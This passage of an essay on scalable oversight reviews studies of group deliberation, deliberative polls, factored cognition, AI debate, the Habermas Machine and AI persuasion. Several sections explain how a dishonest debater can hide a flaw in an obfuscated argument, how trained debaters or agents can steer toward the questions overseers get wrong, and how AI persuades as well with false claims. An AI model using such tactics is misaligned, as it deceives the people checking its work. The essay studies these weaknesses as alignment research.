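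An AI assistant for such a professor could stop ordering meat because she has concluded that eating it is wrong, or keep ordering it because she still eats it. She may want to stop eating meat and fail to, like the woman who stays up too late. Or she may sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and still not want an assistant to enforce that belief. The assistant couldn't learn which is true from her further reflection on the ethics of meat, unless she also thought about what she wanted the assistant to do.

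## What groups conclude when they talk

Christiano expected the hypothetical person of 2012 to surround herself with other people, and his counterfactual loop lets any group be the overseer. In the earlier example, a pension fund gives each of ten questions a day to a panel of twelve. The panel is worth its cost only if twelve people talking together judge better than one of them would alone, or than the fund could by averaging twelve separate answers. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly on questions with checkable answers.

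### When one person can prove it

Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle, known as the Wason selection task, to 143 undergraduates in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 75% of the groups of five or six did. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone, the expected share for a group of *n* would be

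$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^n$$

which is 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. The groups did much better than that, so many must have worked out the answer in conversation. Georgi Karadzhov and colleagues later collected 500 online group discussions of the same task. In 64% of them, members found a better solution than they had found individually. Among the groups that ended with the correct answer, 43.8% had no member who began with it.

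The puzzle suits discussion because anyone who sees the point about the 7 can show it to the others. In experiments by Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier on similar problems, a hesitant member with the right answer could still persuade the rest, which suggests that good arguments explain this success better than confidence does. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such answers *demonstrable*. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share a way of reasoning and have enough information, the member with the answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must be able to see that it is right.

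Discussion can also improve estimates that nobody present can prove. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on a number. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it includes every wild guess. A group can discard wild guesses and build an estimate together, for instance from the height of a familiar building. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake did not spread to the others. For estimates, at least, the pension fund might do better with several small panels than with a single large one.

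### What only one person knows

Suppose all twelve panellists have read a forecast that the mining company's shares will rise, but only one has heard that the mine is poisoning a river. If each person mentions any fact she knows with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that a fact known to *k* people comes up is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^k$$

The forecast has a 98.6% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for the river. Even if someone mentions the river, nobody else can confirm it, and the others have already formed a view from the forecast.

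In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the evidence, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the researchers split the candidate's good points among the members, so that the group had them all but no individual did, fewer than a quarter of groups did. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with scattered evidence were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full evidence.

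The logic puzzle avoids this difficulty because everyone can see all four cards. The difficulty usually remains when people deliberate about how to live, because much of the relevant evidence is one person's experience. If one panellist grew up beside a polluted river, the others may never hear about it, or may treat it as an anecdote.

### When there is nothing to prove

Navajas and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on moral questions. More than 3,000 people rated how acceptable a controversial action was, then tried in groups of three to agree on a rating. Groups that agreed often had a confident member with a moderate view, and members with extreme views who were unsure of them. The confident moderates had the most influence on the result. The process the researchers found was closer to mediation than to the logic puzzle, where a proof spreads through the group. Mediation can lead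 people to agree on a bad answer, even when the mediator is skilled.

Groups behave differently when they have no opposing sides to mediate between. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. They met in groups of about six, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to reach a group decision.

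On all three subjects, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. The largest change was in Colorado Springs, where support for an international climate treaty started near the middle of a ten-point scale and fell by about two points. Boulder's groups already supported the treaty so strongly that they had little room to move. Opinions within each group also became more alike. People gave their final answers privately, so they weren't just agreeing in public to avoid conflict.

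Psychologists call this *group polarisation* and have two main explanations for it. One is that a like-minded group has more arguments for the side it already favours. Suppose six relatives all lean towards keeping a family house, and each has thought of two reasons to keep it and one to sell, with no overlap. Once they have all spoken, each has heard ten new reasons for keeping the house and five for selling. The other is social comparison. People who like to think of themselves as firmly on their group's side discover that others are firmer, and take a firmer position themselves. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence for both, with larger effects for arguments.

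The first mechanism is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on reflection. Each relative responds sensibly to real reasons and may end up with a firmer view that she can defend better than before, but she would have reached a different view if she had talked with different people.

Juries show a related effect. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. When juries rated how severely a defendant deserved punishment, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they set damages in dollars, the award was systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured beforehand. The paper attributes this increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a larger sum are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. It also reports that discussion made awards more erratic.

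### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, the format South Korea used to consult citizens about its nuclear reactors. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known American example, "America in One Room", which differed from the Colorado experiment in almost every respect.

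| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 people from two cities | 523 registered voters from across the United States |
| Groups | About six people with similar politics | About 13 people, assigned at random |
| Length | One short session | Thursday to Sunday, with alternating group discussions and expert panels |
| Help | Discussion only | Trained moderators, arguments for and against each proposal, fact checkers |
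| Task | Reach a group decision, then answer privately | Prepare questions for the experts, then answer privately |
| Comparison group | None | 844 people who answered the same questions but didn't attend |
| Later surveys | None | Ten months later, and before and after the 2020 election |

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor"). Fishkin and his co-authors focus on 26 that sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of one party began at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party at the opposite end, and most of the others who took a position leaned toward their own party's end. After the weekend, the party averages were closer on 22 of the 26, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the people who stayed at home.

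| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
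| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 of these proposals. They could only move inwards, so some of this would have happened by chance, but the change was still significant on every proposal when compared with similar people who stayed at home. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. The comparison group's feelings barely changed.

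Mixed discussion changed what the two parties disagreed about and by how much, but it didn't generally make people moderate, so the result differs less from Colorado's than it first appears. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, which would have counted as polarisation in Boulder, and the gap narrowed because Republicans shifted more in the same direction. Both parties turned against the bond for newborns.

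Most of the change in opinion then disappeared. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines answers to the 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose back to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. The long-term effect on policy views seems to vanish when participants are compared with people who had stayed at home. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

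Voting intentions were the exception. In October 2020, a year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, against 44.6% and 40.8% in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants also followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. However, participants were already about a third of a point more liberal than the comparison group at the start, and more of them had studied beyond high school. Adjusting for such differences with a statistical model still leaves more Biden voters than expected, mostly among people with scores between 3 and 5, but the model can't adjust for differences the survey missed.

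Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to old opinions doesn't matter for public consultation, since the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That seems reasonable for a parliament that wants advice this month, but it is less helpful for an AI that has to serve one of these voters for years. If she went back to her old view of refugees because she forgot what she had learned, her judgement in Dallas deserves more weight, but if she realised that a friendly weekend had swayed her, her judgement in July does. The surveys are equally consistent with both explanations.

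### Which part of the design did the work

Fishkin and his co-authors compared people who attended a full weekend with people who didn't attend, so their results don't show which feature of the weekend mattered. They point to earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information hardly changed their minds. The South Korean panel is a counterexample, since the small shift among people who chose a side came before its three-day session.

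Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues isolated the effect of discussion in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, half the participants discussed airport expansion first and then whether towns should share revenue, while the other half discussed them in the opposite order. Halfway through, each half had discussed only one subject, although everyone had received the same invitation and briefing. Discussion had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, and only a slight one on opinions about the airport, which had been in the news for years.

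Two Finnish experiments come closer to explaining the difference between Colorado and Dallas. Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration, and gave all the groups moderators and rules. The like-minded groups didn't become more extreme, and people who had opposed immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other. Kim Strandberg and colleagues then studied only like-minded groups. Views became more extreme when people talked freely, but not when a moderator enforced rules. These results suggest that moderation and rules can prevent polarisation even when nobody in the group holds the opposing view.

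In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues checked whether small groups in 21 deliberative polls became more uniform, moved towards the nearer extreme, or came round to the opinions of their more privileged members. None of these happened strongly or regularly. This is good evidence that the format avoids the problems seen in Colorado, though several of the researchers, including Fishkin, have spent much of their careers developing it.

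The format itself may also favour some conclusions. In both Dallas and Finland, people became more sympathetic to immigrants. Fishkin and colleagues say that they made every effort to balance the materials and panels, and that many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. The best arguments may really favour immigrants, but it may also be harder to argue politely for deportation in front of a moderator and someone whose cousin might be deported. That social pressure could be good, since it makes people consider someone they had ignored. But an experiment that gives everyone the same moderated setting can't separate its effect from that of the arguments.

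### Agreeing on the question

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, propose that good deliberation should lead to *meta-consensus*, which is agreement about what is at issue rather than on the answer. In a meta-consensus, people accept each other's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently, and accept disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. They also agree on what the options are and how these relate to each other.

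Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through tropical forest in north-eastern Australia. In 2000, a citizens' jury of twelve spent four days considering whether to close it, leave it, stabilise its slopes, cover it in gravel or surface it fully. Some jurors wanted to upgrade the road because they cared most about access for isolated communities, while others cared most about the forest and thought less soil would wash into the water from a better road. By the end, the jurors agreed that the real choice was whether to close the road or keep it open, but they did not all choose the same option.

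Niemeyer and Dryzek claim only that such a group has taken the relevant considerations into account, not that its decision is "right". The drawback is that, on their account, people should consider residents' claims that pollution has damaged their health and epidemiological evidence to the contrary equally valid. That may help keep residents in the conversation, but the pension fund's panel would be unwise to settle the facts about the river that way.

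Agreement on the options helps voting in a precise way. Suppose the brother and sister who disagree about their late mother's house have a younger sister, and the three can keep it, rent it out or sell it.

- The sister prefers keeping to renting, and renting to selling.
- The brother prefers selling to keeping, and keeping to renting, because he would hate to be a landlord.
- The younger sister prefers renting to selling, and selling to keeping.

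If they vote on two options at a time, keeping beats renting, renting beats selling, and selling beats keeping, each by two votes to one. Every option loses to one of the others, so the outcome depends on which vote they take last.

Now suppose they talk and agree that the question is how far to give the house up, with renting halfway between keeping and selling. The brother still wants to sell most, but he now prefers renting to keeping. Renting now beats both alternatives by two to one, although nobody has changed their first choice. The rankings have become *single-peaked*, which means the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. When an odd number of people have such rankings, the middle person's favourite beats every other option.

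List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether this happens in deliberative polls. One can write their measure as

$$S = \max_{L}\, \frac{\text{number of people whose ranking is single-peaked on } L}{\text{number of people}}$$

where *L* is any way of arranging the options in a line. For the siblings, *S* rises from 2/3 to 1. In the polls, it rose after deliberation. List and colleagues found larger increases on subjects that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The increases were also more than a by-product of people coming to favour the same policies.

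The political theorist Ingham (2013) finds no good theoretical reason or solid evidence to believe that deliberation prevents voting paradoxes. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a 2025 master's thesis by Sahrani, supports part of this doubt. Sahrani reproduced a computer model by Rad and Roy in which simulated voters adjust their rankings towards each other's. The rankings can become more single-peaked even though the model includes no shared understanding of the question. A rise in *S* is therefore weak evidence that people have reached meta-consensus.

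Sahrani then built a model of his own from a standard equation for how opinions spread:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds of talk, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to person *j*. In this basic form, if everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly, opinions generally settle on one weighted average of the starting opinions, so the group reaches stable agreement whether or not anyone is right. Sahrani's version adds a bias that keeps people from becoming identical, and he fitted it to the data from America in One Room. It matched the data better when people's influence depended on what he calls ego than when it depended on how much they knew. This simulation of one event proves little about how the participants persuaded each other, but it is a reason not to assume that the best-informed people did the persuading. When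 simulated voters also discussed where the candidates stood on each issue, circular majorities became rarer.

The siblings' agreement also has a drawback that *S* doesn't measure. The brother had a real reason to rank renting last, and the question they settled on leaves it out. The vote works equally well whether he decided that being a landlord matters less than he thought or his sisters chose a description of the problem that left out his reason.

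### Better by what standard?

Moshman and Geil could tell which groups were right once the students had turned over the cards. Researchers who study deliberation about values can't check their groups' conclusions this way. Luskin and colleagues define the target as people's "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. These are close to what Christiano means by preferences-on-reflection, and researchers can't observe them.

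The available measures don't directly show whether deliberation deepens people's judgment. Fishkin and colleagues asked participants to rate the weekend, but the typical answer was close to 10 out of 10, so the ratings couldn't distinguish good discussions from bad ones. Knowledge tests show only whether people learned facts. Asking again ten months later tests whether the new opinions last, and most didn't. Running the same poll with several separate samples would test whether they reach the same conclusions, but they might all do so because they had read the same briefing. In the interview *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025), Fishkin defends deliberation as a remedy for democracy's problems, and the introduction claims that it can reduce polarisation and "deepen public judgment". The Dallas data support the first claim, at least for a short time, but testing the second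 would require a measure of depth.

Landwehr argues in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* that if every preference can change during deliberation, no standard outside the process remains for judging the result. She answers that people derive most preferences from more basic ones that change less. Someone who wants a long life may want vitamins, and therefore fresh vegetables. If they learn that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, they can switch and be better off by a standard they already had.

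This would work for some of the changes in Dallas. Democrats who wanted to help low-paid workers heard that a national minimum wage of $15 ignores differences in local costs, and many withdrew their support. In principle, economists could test whether a lower or more flexible minimum would serve those workers better. Republicans who became willing to accept more refugees may have learned something about refugees or come to care more about them. If they came to care more, the standard itself has changed. Landwehr warns that people are least likely to notice manipulation when it changes these basic preferences, because they no longer have their old ones to judge by.

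## What happens when reasoning is split up or assisted by machines

The voters in Dallas heard whole arguments and could question people who disagreed with them, while people in iterated amplification see only parts of a question and short answers from machines. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly on questions with known answers.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought, the organisation that helped study slow judgements, calls this division of labour *factored cognition*. It experimented with people instead of AI models. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* says the aim was to learn whether approaches like iterated amplification are viable.

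In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a case for it from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the case. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

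| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a case with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have scored 51%, so splitting the argument helped a little. But Ought chose the pass marks behind these figures after seeing the data, and other pass marks gave between 55% and 67% for the fully split cases. The trial also had no group of ordinary readers who saw the whole argument, and the experts who had read the reviews supplied the answers counted as correct, so nobody knows how much splitting reduced accuracy.

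The judges' mistakes are more informative than their scores. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the quotations they were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised they were older, since one is a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation could correct the impression. Under one pass mark, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those they failed to notice that some key evidence was missing. They also tended to believe what they read, rating most false claims as more likely true than not.

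Some true claims failed because their support couldn't be split into pieces. One review made it clear that a film was good through a long paragraph about the small humiliations its heroine puts up with, but no single sentence conveyed much. The doctor's feelings about her work may be like that paragraph. If so, the answer to "What do I enjoy about seeing patients?" will be true but leave out most of what matters to her.

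### Summaries of summaries

A year later, OpenAI split up a much larger task and trained a model on it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, had a version of GPT-3 summarise short sections of a novel, then summarise those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the book. The model learned from human examples and from a reward model, so the project used both training methods proposed for iterated amplification. With the help of the lower-level summaries, people could judge the model's work quickly without having read the books.

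The summaries were sensible, but they were as good as human-written ones for only about 5% of books. GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, and current models can read a whole novel at once, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. A book is also unusually easy to divide because its sections already exist in order, whereas the doctor has to come up with the parts of her question herself.

Combining the answers is a separate difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about handing alignment research to AI agents, warns that people could assemble correct pieces of research into an overconfident conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the same work in the form of a post, adds that recursive reward modelling and debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Suppose three copies each tell the doctor that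 she would be happier at the institute, and she treats each report as favouring the institute by four to one. Starting from even odds, she should be

$$\frac{4^3}{4^3+1} \approx 98.5\%$$

confident if the reports are independent. If all three rest on the same remark she made in March, she has one piece of evidence and should be 80% confident. The reports look the same to her in both cases.

### Two advocates and a judge

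*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, also lets a person judge something too large for her to examine. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and she decides which is right. Suppose one tells the pension fund to buy the mining company's shares, and the other replies that the mine pollutes a river. The first produces a certificate of clean water, and the second says it covers a different site. The overseer then only has to read one line of one document instead of everything about the company. Irving and colleagues hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that training the systems to win would make them honest.

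Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters have no private information, judges often do as well answering the question on their own.

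Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific question about the topic in three short turns each, and participants chose between two answers before and after the debate.

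| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and from debate with weighted voting were statistically significant, but the one on related questions wasn't. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve participants' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Debate clearly did better than a single adviser, but people who had read a debate were still right only 58% of the time on questions where guessing gets 50%. An overseer who is wrong that often would be a poor source of training data by herself.

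*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, about which people already had firm opinions. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, found no overall advantage for the simpler forms of assistance they tested on people.

In later rounds of iterated amplification, models do most of the judging, so it matters whether debate also helps them. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which were told to start from a false belief. When the panel had to agree, discussion reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy that disagreed with the other two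 tended to give in, and in panels of this kind it did so more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from several different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results support the objection to Christiano's reliability amplification that three identical agents are no better than one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the use of debate to provide reward, as the amplified overseer does in RL-based IDA. It also cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the stronger system improved.

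### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes earlier trials in which people played the debaters as well as the judge, on physics problems about icebergs and toy trains. The researchers kept finding ways for debaters to cheat and changing the rules to prevent it. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous phrase and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it spoke, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. The copy wouldn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

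They couldn't stop one kind of cheating, the *obfuscated argument*. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes. Showing that it has factors is easy, but finding them would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater denying that it has factors picks some number *X* and claims that no factor is smaller than *X* and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater likewise says that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

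A judge could learn to dismiss that particular trick. But Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly adds a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten independent claims of this sort, the chance that at least one is false is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

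and the debater who made them doesn't know which. Checking at random is hopeless once the argument is long. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who examines ten has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought this might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". Earlier they had hoped that people could trust a very large argument after checking a few well-chosen parts. They now thought that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive several flaws, and that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. They also pointed out that experts are often right to be confident in things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. The doctor may be in that position about herself, because after years on the wards she might know that she would miss them and still lose a debate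 about whether she would.

### Putting a probability on every claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the hidden flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob wins if Alice can't tell where his probabilities are wrong.

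In the RSA example, Bob might give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. To beat him, Alice would have to know which side of *X* the factors lie on, and she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does, so an obfuscated argument gains her nothing on average.

The cost falls on honest arguments. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent steps, all of them correct. If Bob gives each step 99% instead of 100%, the conclusion falls from certainty to

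$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

although he is only one point out on any step. By contrast, if she has 101 independent pieces of evidence and needs only a majority of them to hold, Bob can lower each from 90% to 80% and the conclusion stays almost certain.

The original theorem's definition of stability contained an error, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a 2026 revision. The corrected result is a proof about idealised debaters, and it solves half of the problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell honest but delicate arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new rules reject both. Rejecting an honest argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues reasonably add that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. But close decisions about how to live often depend on just such a combination.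 If the doctor would choose the institute when her evenings matter slightly more to her than her patients, and the hospital when they matter slightly less, there may be no stable argument for either job.

### Mistakes that people make every time

All these schemes eventually put a question to a person and rely on her answer. Random errors matter less, because one can ask again or ask someone else. In 2025 Irving considered errors that everyone makes, in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumed that people are wrong about only a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

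$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *H(x)* is the human answer to question *x*, μ is how often each question comes up, and ε is the limit on errors. He then lets Bob overrule the human on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any errors of that size.

The difficulty lies in μ. Suppose overseers are wrong about 1,000 of a million ordinary questions, an error rate of 0.1%. Debaters trained to win may learn to end every debate on one of those 1,000, and then the overseers are always wrong. The same can happen without debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training agents on human approval will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

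A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, and that developers might otherwise raise ε until the system stopped being useful, then lower it a little. Using a larger team works for the mining company's pollution, but it is much less promising for the doctor's evenings, because a team of experts with a year to work is not obviously more likely to be right about them than she is.

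### A machine that writes the group's opinion

The questions in the experiments above, such as what a critic meant or how an iceberg moves, had an answer key or something close to one. Carro and colleagues mention an exception, an earlier study of debate on subjective questions. The largest experiments on AI help with contested questions concern public policy, where facts and values are mixed.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator called the *Habermas Machine*, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. 5,734 people in Britain took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five who never spoke to each other.

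1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The machine put forward the drafts that did best in a simulated election.
3. The members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine revised the statement, and they voted again.

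Tessler and colleagues also trained some participants as mediators and paid them for success, but group members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Over a session, the larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points, so the groups became less divided. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't change. The machine's revised statements also reflected minority opinions, which had a weight of about 36% although minorities made up 29% of members on average.

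Another 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier to seek asylum in Britain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Opinions on Brexit stayed the same. The participants wrote alone and met nobody, yet they became more sympathetic to immigrants, as people had in Dallas and Finland. This counts against the explanation that social pressure in a moderated room caused the earlier shifts.

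The machine may have changed participants' opinions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted further when more of the machine's statements leaned one way, and found no significant relationship. Opinions converged in a similar way in rounds that the human mediator won, so the cause may be mediation in general. Still, the designers had trained the machine to write whatever the members would endorse. After two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written themselves. The statement may have expressed something they already thought but hadn't put into words, or they may have liked a well-written paragraph and adopted its opinion.

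The machine doesn't check facts, so if a group holds false beliefs, its statement may repeat them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, people have speculated a lot about AI in deliberation but measured relatively little. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but holds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. People who never meet can agree on a paragraph without learning anything about each other.

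### When the machine is trying to win

Christopher Summerfield, one of the machine's designers, also worked on the most thorough study of AI persuasion so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a person in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The figures measure how much further opinions moved than they did after a chat about something unrelated.

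| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the subjects, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No human persuader beat the AI's average by a statistically significant margin. In a separate experiment, AI raised about three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to collect for the charity.

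Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were associated with about the same change in opinion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

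That is a problem for a deliberative procedure that depends on people weighing what AI assistants tell them. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody would give the doctor's copies that instruction. But in RL-based IDA, training favours whatever earns her approval, and if false claims earn as much approval as true ones, training won't favour the true ones. Limiting her to a handful of short answers, as the tree does, would make the AI only as persuasive as a very good human debater, which may offer some protection.

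Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The opinions people formed in Dallas faded too, so fading doesn't distinguish persuasion from good deliberation.

### How to tell help from persuasion

A better test would vary the side the AI takes. Suppose researchers recruit several hundred people who are each choosing between two jobs, labelled A and B at random. Some talk to an AI that argues for A, some to one that argues for B, some to one that only helps them split up the question, and the rest think alone. One can then measure

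$$\text{steering} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{AI argues for A}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{AI argues for B})$$

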